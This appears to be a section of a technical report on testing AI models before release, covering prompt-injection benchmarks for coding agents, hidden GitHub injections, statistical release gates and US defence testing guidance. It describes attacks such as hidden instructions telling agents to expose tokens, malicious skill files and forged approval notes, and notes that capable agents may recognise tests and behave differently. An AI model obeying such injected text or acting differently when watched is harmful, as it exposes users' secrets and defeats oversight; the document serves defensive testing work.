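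A gate that required AgentDojo's fixed attacks to succeed less than 5% of the time would have accepted Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MetaSecAlign. A developer can reach a low score on any fixed list by training the model on similar prompts, so a low score is weak evidence that the model will resist new attacks. Replaying a list is still an easy way to check whether an update has brought back an old weakness. As with the quick image attacks, a model that passes should go on to a stronger test, in this case a new search for attacks that work against the exact release candidate with its filters on.

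Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker plenty of computing power and, when it attacked filters, the confidence score for each attempt. A real outsider may have neither, so the success rates describe a worst case. But automated search can miss attacks that people find. On a selected set of cases, it succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a public contest collectively succeeded on every case.

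The choice of attacker also affects the result. Hofer and colleagues treat an injection as an optimisation problem. If *u* is everything in the agent's input that the attacker cannot change, *a* is the attacker's text and *C* combines the two, the attacker tries to

maximise over *a*: *P*(*y* | *C*(*u*, *a*))

where *y* is the output the attacker wants. An attacker who does not know what the user will ask can maximise the sum of this probability over many likely tasks. These general-purpose injections worked as well as ones written for a single task, or better.

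On a small open model, Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of cases and GCG in 24.1%. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded about 5% of the time, or 30% when one success in four attempts was enough. These two figures must cover different sets of attempts, since four attempts with a 5% success rate could succeed in at most 20% of cases. Injections that Hofer and colleagues developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5. A factory that develops its attacks on a small model and replays them on a stronger one could therefore wrongly conclude that the stronger model is robust. Some attacker models also refused to write attacks, which a tester might mistake for robustness in the target.

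### Rewording, typing errors and changes of format

A language model also has to cope with people who write badly but mean no harm. To check this, testers take tasks the model can already do and write several versions of each, with different wording, typing errors or a different layout. A person checks that the meaning has not changed. A model might complete 90 of 100 tasks in each of five wordings but only 75 in all five, so an average score can hide inconsistency. Layout is easy to vary in AgentDojo, which passes tool results to the model as YAML but lets testers substitute another format.

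Harmless rewording of a user's request can also change the result of an attack. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports tests in which users asked coding agents to set up a project whose configuration file contained an attack. Against OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 25% of the time after an ordinary request, 12.5% after a terse one and 32.5% after a vague one with typing errors. Each figure comes from roughly 40 runs, so some of the difference may be chance. Warnings varied more with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. It raised an alert in 38.9% of runs after the ordinary request but in only about 14% after each of three reworded versions. Attack tests that use only tidy, complete requests may therefore overstate how often an agent will raise alerts in daily use.

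### Coding agents as a target

A coding agent reads text from outsiders and may also hold passwords and have permission to change the product. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security programme in which a harmless-looking code repository put a Claude Code user's credentials at risk. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text on Microsoft's development platform could lead an agent to use the developer's permissions to access sensitive data.

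In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub for text that the website hides from people but agents still receive. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the agents that a project's maintainers use to sort reports, review changes or run builds. In one case, an ordinary-looking bug report about Google's Gemini command-line tool contained a hidden instruction for the project's agent to expose an access token. About one attack in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied their targets. Months later, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online, some in reports that maintainers had closed.

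Nakibly and Babo then replayed the attacks on five models with imitation tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest, obeyed eight of the 43 attacks (19%), and the other four models obeyed none. Nakibly and Babo also ran each case without the hidden text, and counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action disappeared. This control is worth copying because it separates the effect of an attack from what the agent would have done anyway.

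The four perfect scores need careful interpretation. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, so part of its perfect score came from not doing the work. GPT-5.6 Terra answered every item and obeyed none of the attacks, which is a better result for a software factory. This test also used a fixed list of attacks that had not been tuned to these models.

Inspect Evals includes *CodeIPI*, a ready-made test of how coding agents handle prompt injection. It gives an agent 45 small bug-fixing jobs, 35 of which have an injection in the bug report, code comments, documentation or configuration. The container has no network access and holds fake secrets called canaries. The scorer checks the agent's output for leaked canaries, checks for commands that the attacker wanted, and compares file hashes from before and after the run.

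| Model | Injections resisted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.1% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.7% | 44.4% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini resisted the same share of injections, but GPT-4o mini finished fewer than half of its tasks. Injections in bug reports and code comments worked best overall, probably because the agent has to read both closely to fix the bug. All five models are now old. The results also predate a correction to the rule-based scorer, which had not been checking tool results for leaked canaries and so may have missed some leaks.

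A model's score may not carry over to a different agent. In *Beyond the Payload*, an attack in a test file succeeded against GPT-5.4 51.3% of the time inside Codex but only 11.8% inside OpenCode, another coding agent. The factory should therefore test the model together with the agent software, instructions and tools it will use. The test can run in a copy of the repository that has fake secrets, no network connection, and attacks placed everywhere an outsider can write. The agent should get access to the real repository only after it has completed its tasks and resisted the attacks in the copy.

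Attack tests should also cover packages and add-ons. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) examines malicious "skills", instruction files that extend a coding assistant. When a skill named a package for the model to use, some Qwen2.5-Coder models adopted it in up to 87.5% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in at most about 13%. These models are small and old, but the test would be easy to repeat on a current one.

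Attackers may also be able to exploit the factory's own messages. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 hidden notes that projects used to coordinate their agents, including 47 that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can type the same text. Nakibly and Babo did not see an attacker copy a project's real notes, and did not test whether the software that reads the notes checks who wrote them. In any case, a gate should accept only signed attestations as approvals, not text in a comment.

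A passing result applies only to the model version the factory tested. DoD's *Play*, a guide to development pipelines that use AI, warns that vendors may update a model without notice. It advises teams to freeze the model version until they have retested the new one, to treat prompts as code with reviews and version numbers, and to give AI tools as few permissions as possible. Limiting permissions helps even when the injection test misses a weakness, because an agent without access to a password cannot leak it.

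### What remains unsolved

*AI Forge* (2026) is a research plan from DARPA (the US defence research agency), the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The plan sets out five open problems in adversarial robustness.

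Some attackers keep probing a system and adjusting their approach, and AI systems could make thousands of such attempts a second. DARPA wants defences that recognise this probing and respond to it without making the system unusable. The results from Nasr and colleagues support DARPA's view that fixed defences are insufficient.

A group of agents must also stay reliable after an attacker takes control of one of them or of the messages between them. An injection test on a single agent does not cover this, and the unsigned approval notes on GitHub show how exposed those messages can be.

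DARPA also considers it probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of training data collected from the internet, so it asks for ways to limit the damage from poisoned data. A related problem is protecting models that keep learning after release, since an attacker could slowly feed them bad data. A release gate would not catch this because the factory tested the weights before they changed.

The last of the five problems is measurement. DARPA asks for common measures of performance under adaptive attack and for repeatable tests that reflect realistic threats, so that officials can base deployment decisions on the results. The plan also says that current static benchmarks do not credibly predict how agents will perform in real use, and that capable agents can learn to recognise a test and behave differently in it. An agent that notices fake secrets in an isolated container might resist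 an injection there that it would follow in the real repository.

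## How test results decide whether a model is released

A robustness test produces a number, and a gate uses that number to release the model, block it or refer it to a person. Suppose the bank is using version 7 of its reply-drafting model, and the team has fine-tuned version 8 on newer conversations. The factory must decide whether version 8 may replace version 7, using estimates that each come from a limited number of attempts.

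### One candidate at the gate

Some tests take minutes and others take days, so they cannot all run after every change. The following hypothetical schedule could work for the bank.

| When | What runs | What version 8 must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | Signature check, file scan, 200 attacks that version 7 resisted, 100 ordinary replies | Valid files, no success for an old attack, replies as good as before |
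| Every night | About 1,100 jailbreak attempts on each version, plus requests with typing errors | A jailbreak rate shown to be less than two points above version 7's |
| Before release | About 6,000 varied prompt injections, a new adaptive search for attacks, a backdoor scan, and people reading every flagged output | No leak of another customer's data, no unexplained backdoor alarm |

OpenSSF's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a white paper on securing machine-learning pipelines, divides a model's life cycle into nine stages. The tests in the first row fit its continuous integration stage, where automated checks run on each update. The pre-release tests belong just before continuous deployment. In another stage, continuous training, new data automatically triggers retraining and redeployment. A retrained model has new weights, so it should go through the gate like any other candidate.

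A gate also needs a rule for unclear results. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a gate that deploys an agent if the tests pass and cover enough of its behaviour, blocks it if they fail, and refers it to a person if the result is inconclusive or the coverage is too low. The paper's reason for the review is that teams may prefer to accept some unclear results rather than block them all. That is reasonable when a test checks the tone of a reply, but when it checks for leaks of customer data, the bank should treat "inconclusive" as "not passed" and let the reviewer order more tests.

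Sometimes the bank will want to release a model that has failed testing. The team that trained the model should not be able to approve this exception alone. A security reviewer and the manager whose department would bear the loss should both have to sign it. The exception should name one exact model file, state what will limit the damage (such as removing the model's access to account balances) and expire on a fixed date.

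The factory should fully retest a model after any change to its weights, including compression, or to its standing instructions, tools or filters. It should do the same when someone discovers a poisoned data source or a new attack that works on similar models. If only the judge changes, the factory can rescore the stored outputs without attacking the model again.

### Fixed limits and rules against getting worse

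An absolute threshold sets the same limit for every version, such as leaks in fewer than 1% of attempts. A non-regression rule compares the candidate with the version in use. Each can miss a problem that the other would catch. If the leak rate rises from 0.2% to 0.9%, the model still meets the absolute threshold even though leaks have become more than four times as common. If a non-regression rule allows a rise of half a percentage point per release, the rate can go from 2% to 6% over eight releases. OpenSSF describes an attacker who exploits such gradual drift by feeding slightly unrepresentative data into each round of retraining. The bank therefore needs both rules, and should also compare each candidate with an old version kept as a fixed reference.

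Averages can hide regressions too. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a pipeline that counts flips, which are tests that one version passes and the other fails. If version 8 resists 15 attacks that worked on the old version but fails against 15 that the old version resisted, its average is unchanged, yet the bank has 15 new problems to examine. Some flips will happen by chance. An attack that works 10% of the time on both versions will appear as a new failure in 9% of comparisons. AgentDevel also counts flips on the examples it uses to improve the agent, so its counts could look better than they would on new cases.

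How the gate handles uncertainty matters even more. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares three rules. In its example, the candidate is truly 0.20 worse on some score, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error of the measured difference is 0.10. The paper gives the release probabilities for the last two rules, and the probability for the first can be derived from the same assumptions.

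| Rule | Release if | Chance of releasing the worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | The measured drop is within the tolerance | 6.7% |
| No detected harm | The data do not show that the drop exceeds the tolerance | 55.8% |
| Non-inferiority | The data show that the drop is within the tolerance | 0.083% |

Releasing a model because "we found no significant regression" applies the no-detected-harm rule, which in this example releases a clearly worse model more than half the time. The rule also rewards teams for testing less, because four times as many tests would halve the standard error and reduce the chance of releasing the worse model to about 9%.

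Non-inferiority is the right rule for a security gate, but it needs a lot of data. With the same standard error of 0.10, a team using this rule would release a candidate identical to the old version only 13% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 25 times as many tests.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) found a similar drawback in simulations. Its gate calculates the probability that a candidate is at least three percentage points worse than the current version. In the stricter of two settings, it refers the candidate to a human reviewer at 40% and blocks it at 80%. With this setting, it held back 24% to 49% of unchanged candidates. With 200 test cases, the calculated probability averaged 64% for candidates that were worse, so a typical bad candidate would go to a reviewer rather than be blocked. Such a gate needs reviewers with enough time to check the candidates it refers, many of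 which will be fine.

### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose version 8 resists 300 independent injection attempts out of 300. If the true success rate were 1%, a run with no successes would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after *n* attempts with no success, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

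A rate of 1% may still be far too high. An attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

It is better to start from the number of attempts an attacker can make. If the bank blocks a sender after 100 messages and wants the chance of a leak within those messages to stay below 5%, the attacker's success rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%. Showing that takes about 5,840 attempts without a success, so the schedule above includes about 6,000 injections before release.

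A gate that allows no successes will also reject many good models. Allowing one or two gives a good model a better chance of passing, but the test then needs more attempts to support the same claim. The table lists how many attempts are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below 1%.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
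|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The team must choose the row before the test. If it adds attempts only after seeing a failure, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

Comparing two versions takes more data than checking one against a limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the jailbreak rate from 2% to 4% (80% power), the bank needs about 1,140 attempts on each version, assuming a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate. If the bank cares only about increases, a one-sided test needs about 900 per version. With 100 attempts on each version, the expected results would be two and four successful jailbreaks, a difference chance could easily produce.

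### When attempts depend on one another

These figures assume that each attempt is independent of the others. Attack tests rarely work like that, because they usually contain several wordings of the same request, and a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the rest. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of attempts per goal and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same goal. Suppose the 300 injections were ten wordings for each of 30 goals, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 5.5, so the 300 attempts are worth about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%. If all ten wordings always gave the same result, the limit would be almost 10%. The comparison of 2% with 4% would need about 6,270 attempts per version instead of 1,140.

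A clean run contains no successes to compare, so the bank would have to estimate the correlation from earlier versions that failed. Adding goals is also more informative than adding wordings.

Dependence between attempts also changes the attacker's chances. Suppose one goal in ten is vulnerable, with a 10% success rate per attempt, and the rest are safe. The average success rate is 1%. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Here, 100 attempts at a randomly chosen goal succeed only about 10% of the time, but an attacker who knows which goal is vulnerable will almost certainly succeed. A release gate should therefore report the success rate for the worst group of goals as well as the average.

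Repeated attempts can be strongly dependent. Given the 17.8% single-attempt success rate in the Claude Opus 4.6 tests described earlier, about 86% of attacks would have succeeded within ten independent tries, but the actual figure was 78.6% after 200. The formula can also underestimate the risk, since an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than one making independent attempts. For the same reason, an adaptive search does not estimate a rate. The model fails if the search finds a leak, but if it finds none, the bank has learned only that this search with this budget did not work.

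The bank can detect a rise with fewer attacks if it runs the same ones on both versions and compares the results attack by attack. In the best case, every attack that worked on version 7 also works on version 8, and so do an extra 2% of attacks. About 400 shared attacks would then be enough to detect the rise. The bank would need more if many results flip at random.

### A pass mark in practice

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) presents a framework in which every model must pass a robustness test before deployment. The data scientist and the security engineer must both approve each new version. The framework assigns security duties to eight roles, from the business owner to a dedicated security engineer. It also requires a signed record of the training data and settings, and a way to return immediately to the last verified version.

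The researchers applied it to a pedestrian detection model for self-driving cars, using street photographs from 27 cities. They combined four defences, including adversarial training. The table gives the miss rate for pedestrians who were reasonably large and visible, averaged over nine permitted levels of false alarms.

| Condition | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9% | 11.4% |
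| Training data poisoned with 10% probability | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| FGSM and DeepFool together | 61.4% | 22.8% |

DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The defences greatly reduced the damage from every attack, but with them the car would fail to detect slightly more people even when it was not under attack. Average processing time rose from 39 to 47 milliseconds per image.

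A model must keep at least 80% of its baseline performance under FGSM and DeepFool at a stated strength. This pass mark is less convincing because the policy does not define "performance" for this purpose. If it means the share of pedestrians detected, the defended model passes easily, keeping 96% of its baseline under FGSM and 92% under DeepFool. But the miss rate is closer to what matters for a car, and it rises by 31% under FGSM and 59% under DeepFool, which looks more like a failure.

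Zhang and colleagues also set the threshold to match their own results, so their model predictably meets it. The attacks are a weak basis for a release decision. FGSM takes a single step, and the DeepFool setting controls how far the attack goes past the point of error, not the total size of the change. Stronger attacks might have produced a different decision. The researchers warn that settings chosen for pedestrian detection could be counterproductive elsewhere. A bank could copy the mandatory test and the double approval, but it would need its own attacks and limits.

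Evidence about gates in daily use is scarce. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies in November for *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, but not all of them deal with release gates, because the review also covers monitoring, documentation and auditing. Some of the studies describe "fail-closed" gates, which block a model unless all the required evidence is present. Others describe gates that adjust the checks to the risk, so that a high-risk model needs human approval and a low-risk one gets a lighter review.

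Many of the 44 studies propose a design or a prototype, and few follow one through long-term use in a real organisation. The review also cites an analysis of 53,925 open-source repositories, which found that developers used simple experiment-tracking tools much more than checks on deployed models. The two reviewers initially agreed only slightly better than chance on which full papers to include, so another team might have picked a different set. Even so, the literature describes many ways to build a release gate but contains little evidence of how many bad models these gates stop.

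### Whether defences still work when combined

A factory may test one defence against poisoning and another against altered images, then deploy both. In *Landseer* (2026), Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues examined whether such defences still work together. They surveyed 35 published defences and found that 11 had no public code. They added 11 defences to their testing framework and ran them in about 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with a small image classifier.

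Adversarial training conflicted with a method for removing backdoors after training, and with watermarks, which help owners prove that a model is theirs. But removing suspicious training examples before adversarial training, as a defence against poisoning, improved both the detection of those examples and robustness to altered images. When a later defence was present, removing outliers before adding a watermark gave better results than removing them afterwards.

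Sharma and colleagues found that defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations. They count any change above 2% as interference, including improvements, although they treat differences of up to 3% as normal variation when reproducing a published result. Some of the interference may therefore be noise. The study is still a good reason to test the finished model with every defence in place. Passing separate tests does not show that two defences work together, and adding a watermark after the robustness test should trigger a retest.

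### Tying a result to one model file

OpenSSF describes an attacker who breaks into the model store and replaces an approved model just before deployment. A signed attestation prevents this if the deployment system checks it. For version 8, the process would be:

1. The test system computes a hash of every model file, as it would for a model signature.
2. It runs the tests and writes a statement containing those hashes, the results and the threshold.
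3. It adds hashes of the test set, attack code, judge, standing instructions and filters, along with the number of attempts and the random seeds.
4. It signs the statement with an identity that the development team cannot use.
5. Before deployment, another system hashes the files again and refuses to continue unless they match the statement and the result meets the policy.

Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the old test result no longer applies. If the bank uses a vendor's model over the internet, it has no file to hash and can record only the version name and date, which is much weaker evidence.

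An auditor can hash the model in use and confirm that the signed result belongs to it. The auditor can also check who signed the result, whether the test came before the release, whether the threshold was the one in force, and who approved any exception. If the bank kept the prompts and outputs, the auditor can rescore them or repeat the test. A new run of a language model will rarely match the first exactly, but a large difference needs an explanation. For example, if the bank reported 5 successes in 1,140 attempts and the auditor finds 40 in the same number, chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

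The attestation is not evidence that the attacks were strong. OpenSSF warns that someone may poison the test data so that a bad model passes. A hash shows that the test set is the approved one, but not that the approved set was clean. An auditor who receives only the passing report also cannot see earlier failures, so the factory should record every run in a log that nobody can edit.

OpenSSF's tools cover much of the surrounding work.

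| Tool | Where it fits | Use in a release gate |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Before adopting outside software | Assesses how well a project handles security |
| Allstar | Code repositories | Enforces reviews, including for changes to tests and thresholds |
| SLSA | Building and training | Records where and how the pipeline produced the model |
| Sigstore | Before deployment and retraining | Signs models and verifies signatures |
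| GUAC | Across pipelines | Traces which models used a bad dataset and need retraining |

None of these tools measures robustness.

### Whether a fixed gate teaches developers to pass the test

Developers who see the same test at every release will learn to pass it. They may do this without meaning to cheat, by fixing each reported failure until none remain. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks can then be badly misleading, as Nasr and colleagues showed with their adaptive attacks, and this is a strong objection to basing a release on such a list.

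Hiding the test set, as StrongDM did with many of its scenarios, stops developers from training on the exact prompts, but they still learn something from each result. Suppose a team submits ten versions, each with a true attack success rate of 1%, to a gate that requires no successful attacks in 300 fresh attempts. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The gate should therefore limit submissions or require more attempts after each failed submission. If developers need to see the prompts a model failed on to fix a problem, those prompts should move to the public list and new ones should replace them.

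Another reply is to change the attacks regularly. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports a case study in which the set of test questions kept changing and the gate still caught severe regressions early. That gate checked things like answer quality and response time, so the study shows that a changing test can work in a pipeline, but not that it stops attackers. Changing the attacks also makes scores hard to compare over time, since version 8 may score worse than version 7 only because its test was harder. The bank can solve this by running version 7 on the new attacks as well.

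Even a small set of new attacks can be useful. If version 8 resists the whole fixed list but falls for 5% of new attacks, 60 independent new attempts have about a 95% chance of exposing it. The new attacks need to come from different methods, because a team can overfit to one attack generator just as it can to one list, and new prompts from that generator would not reveal the problem.

Independent testers can try methods that the developers never considered, so they are the best answer to this objection. Their work is too slow and expensive to repeat for every change, so it should be done before major releases. The testers also have to be independent in practice. In the framework by Zhang and colleagues, one of the two people who approve a model is the data scientist, whose role includes training it, and the researchers accept that small teams may have to merge roles. A bank with a small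 team could hire outside testers and have them report to its risk department. If they break a model that passed every automated test, the bank should add their attacks to the next version of the gate and check whether models already in use have the same weakness.

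## Robustness testing in US defence software pipelines

The US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since 2025, runs software factories and funds its own tools for testing AI models. Its chief information officer oversees the security process that every system must pass, while other offices publish advice and tools for testing how models behave. A model can therefore pass the security process with very little robustness testing.

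That process ends with an authorisation to operate, in which a senior figure called the authorising official accepts the system's risks. The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), now in its second version, explains how to apply the process to AI. Defence organisations can choose how to follow the guide, which is advisory, but they cannot skip the authorisation.

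### From development to authorisation

Suppose a team is building a detector that finds people and vehicles in drone images. The infrastructure that hosts the detector needs an authorisation to operate. The model does not need its own, but the team must assess it and add the evidence to the infrastructure's authorisation package.

1. **Develop.** The team uses a DevSecOps pipeline, which DoD prefers, or another modern method that tests each change before release.
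2. **Check the parts.** The team verifies the integrity of the software and model files, reviews the code, examines its suppliers and lists the components in a software bill of materials.
3. **Scan and harden.** Scanners look for known vulnerabilities, and the team fixes what they find and tightens the configuration.
4. **Test performance.** The team tests the hardened model on data to confirm that its performance is acceptable. If engineers later change the infrastructure to fix a flaw, the team tests the model again in case the fix has harmed it.
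5. **Assemble the package.** The team adds the test and scan results, along with a record of where the model came from and how it was trained.
6. **Decide.** An assessor reviews the package, and the authorising official approves or refuses the system.

The guide contains no pass marks. DoD says that no single set of criteria suits every system, and advises teams to ask the authorising official what each gate must validate. But it also says that these officials are not responsible for model performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. DoD leaves performance expectations to a separate Responsible AI Toolkit. An official who never asks about fog or adversarial inputs could therefore approve the detector without seeing results for either.

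Most of the steps test the infrastructure or the files.

| Step | What it examines | Does it test robustness? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier review | The origin of data, models and hardware | No, but it can reduce the risk of poisoned data |
| Integrity checks and code review | Changes to files, and flaws in code | No |
| Vulnerability scans | Known flaws in software and infrastructure | No |
| Performance testing | The model's results on test data | Only if the data include degraded or adversarial inputs |
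| Retest after a fix | Whether the fix harmed the model | Only if the team repeats its robustness tests |
| Penetration testing | Ways into the system | Only if the testers also attack the model's inputs |

The guide lists evasion attacks, in which someone chooses inputs that fool a model in use, among 23 threats to deployed systems. It recommends the same response to all 23: configuration control, identity checks, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. These measures can keep an attacker away from the detector, but they do not help it recognise a truck painted to evade detection. The guide lists penetration testing as a control for development but not for deployed systems.

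DoD comes closest to requiring an adversarial test in its advice on acquiring AI, which says teams need to test the AI in a realistic contested environment, live or simulated. The advice does not specify attacks or limits.

### Findings that nobody can fix

If a scan finds a high or critical flaw that the team cannot fix before deployment, the authorising official can either refuse authorisation or accept the risk and justify the decision in a plan of action and milestones. This document records unresolved weaknesses and tracks the work on them. A system with too little evidence can receive only a limited authorisation with conditions.

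This procedure suits ordinary software flaws, which usually have a severity rating and eventually a patch, but a weakness to adversarial inputs may have neither. There is no agreed way to decide whether a detector that misses half its targets under attack has a "critical" flaw, and retraining may only reduce the problem. A realistic plan for the drone detector would therefore restrict its use, for example by requiring an operator to confirm every detection, and set a date for a new test.

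Teams can also update models without testing their robustness. Adding a model to an approved system does not usually require a new authorisation, although the authorising official can demand one. DoD asks for vulnerability and code scans whenever a team adds a model, but these scans could give the same results for a detector before and after retraining, even if retraining made it much less robust.

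DoD encourages its organisations to reuse one another's evidence to avoid repeating tests, provided they check that the evidence fits the new use. For example, testing a detector under clear desert skies would provide little evidence of how well it works over a foggy harbour.

### What the testing guidance asks for

DoD's research and engineering office published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 for government test teams. The guidebook deals with robustness directly and advises teams to measure average and worst-case performance separately, because the two may need different methods.

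Testers traditionally measure a system under selected conditions and estimate its performance in between. If a drone detector works well at haze levels 1 and 2, they expect it to work at 1.5. This is reasonable for equipment whose performance changes smoothly, but a machine-learning model can fail abruptly between two conditions it handles well. DoD warns that the traditional method tends to make such models look more predictable than they are. Its guidebook suggests automated searches in which each result determines the next test, and formal methods where they can bound the worst error. The search tools need a simulated environment that DoD has accredited for the purpose.

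The guidebook also distinguishes a model's robustness from that of the whole system. A detector's worst errors may occur in situations that rarely arise on a mission, or exactly when the mission depends on the detector. One way to protect the system is runtime assurance, in which a monitor decides whether to trust the model on each input and, if not, switches to a more dependable alternative.

Suppose the detector fails on 10% of images. The monitor catches 90% of these failures and sends the images to a human operator, who reads 80% of them correctly. The monitor also sends the operator 5% of the images that the detector would have read correctly, and the operator gets 80% of those right too. The system as a whole then fails on

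(10% × 10%) + (10% × 90% × 20%) + (90% × 5% × 20%) = 3.7%

of images. The improvement depends on the monitor, so an attacker who finds images that fool the detector without alerting the monitor can undo much of it. The guidebook accordingly asks testers to check the monitor, the switch between the two and the alternative, including whether a human operator would be too tired or slow to take over.

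The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published four testing frameworks in May 2024. They cover the model, its integration into a larger system, its human users and its performance in operations. CDAO (2024) says the model framework addresses data integrity, bias, resilience and drift (gradual change in a model's data or performance). It described the four frameworks as a first step and promised more detailed guidebooks. The six self-assessment questions on CDAO's readiness page, *Testing and Evaluation*, cover metrics, integration and monitoring but do not mention robustness or attacks.

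Neither the guidebook nor the frameworks require teams to run any particular robustness test. The guidebook describes itself as "consensus-based guidance" and leaves problems specific to generative AI to later editions.

Some of the policies behind the guidance are mandatory. DoD's directive on autonomous weapons requires a review panel to confirm, before formal development, that there are plans to test the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible action by an adversary. This review would apply to a drone that selected and attacked targets by itself, but not to one that only labelled images for an analyst. A separate instruction requires teams to verify and validate the data behind AI models, which the guidebook interprets to include checking for poisoning.

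### The JATIC tools

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is CDAO's programme to supply software for these tests. *CDAO JATIC*, by the JATIC contractor Kitware, describes defence testing as fragmented, with different programmes building their own tools and few guarantees that the tools work together. JATIC has three main parts relevant to robustness.

**MAITE** (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering) provides the common interface. A tester wraps a model, a dataset and a metric in standard formats, and MAITE runs them together. The tester can also supply an augmentation, which changes each image before the model receives it.

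The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) can degrade images realistically by simulating haze, raindrops on a lens, vibration, poor focus and air turbulence. Some of its tools model the physics of the camera, so a team can test whether a detector would still work with a cheaper sensor before buying one. Engineers can install only the components they need, which matters in secure environments that ban certain software libraries.

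IBM Research built **HEART** (Hardened Extensions of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) from its larger library of attacks and defences. HEART offers a selection of these methods for the defence sector and classifies them by whether an attacker could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make and how much they assume the attacker knows about the model.

MAITE accepts both a haze filter from NRTK and an attack from HEART as augmentations, so a tester can swap one for the other while keeping the same detector, images and metric. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* presents this division of work as a way to make tests modular and reproducible. A factory could run both tests from one script and put the results in the same authorisation package.

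### Testing an object detector

The published examples use mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, and averages the result over types of object. A detection counts as right if it has the correct label and its box overlaps the reference box enough:

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box

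In the examples, a detection must have an overlap of at least 0.5 to count. If both boxes are 10 pixels square and the detector's box is 3 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 70 ÷ 130, or 0.54, so the detection counts. At 4 pixels, the overlap falls to 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43, which is too low.

HEART's *DoD Tutorial* demonstrates an adversarial test through a fictional test engineer who uses five drone images and the DETR detector. She attacks the detector with PGD, a gradient attack that works in repeated steps, then adds JPEG compression as a defence. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis test for natural damage by applying 30 levels of haze to a single drone image and running the YOLOv11 detector.

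| Detector | Change to the images | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| DETR | None | 1.00 |
| DETR | PGD | 0.08 |
| DETR with JPEG compression | PGD | 0.27 |
| YOLOv11 | None | 1.00 |
| YOLOv11 | Haze factor of about 2.5 | About 0 |

The two examples use different detectors and images, so their scores cannot show whether haze or an attack is worse. Both use the detector's own output on the unchanged images as the reference, so the scores on those images are perfect, and mAP measures how far the output changes rather than how often it is correct. If the detector misses a person in the original image and misses the same person in haze, the score does not fall. DETR's output on the clean images even includes skis and a snowboard, although the pictures show streets from above. A release test therefore needs labels that people have checked.

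The haze test shows how a team can use a performance curve to set an operating limit. RichardWebster and Veenhuis found that mAP fell almost linearly as the haze thickened, and that small objects disappeared sooner than medium-sized ones. In their sample report, they warn that haze factors above 1.5 would require mitigation or more training, although a team would still have to work out how much real haze that setting represents. They also attribute part of the pattern to a depth map that makes haze thicker near the horizon, but the published code runs the haze filter without one.

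In a second test, RichardWebster and Veenhuis added up to 275 water droplets to the lens. The results were more erratic because the position of the droplets mattered as well as their number. They recommend repeating the test with several random arrangements.

The attack results have more serious problems. The PGD settings allow only one step of 0.01 within a budget of 0.03, so the attack is much weaker than a normal PGD test. The fall to 0.08 still shows that the detector is fragile, but surviving this attack would have been very weak evidence of robustness.

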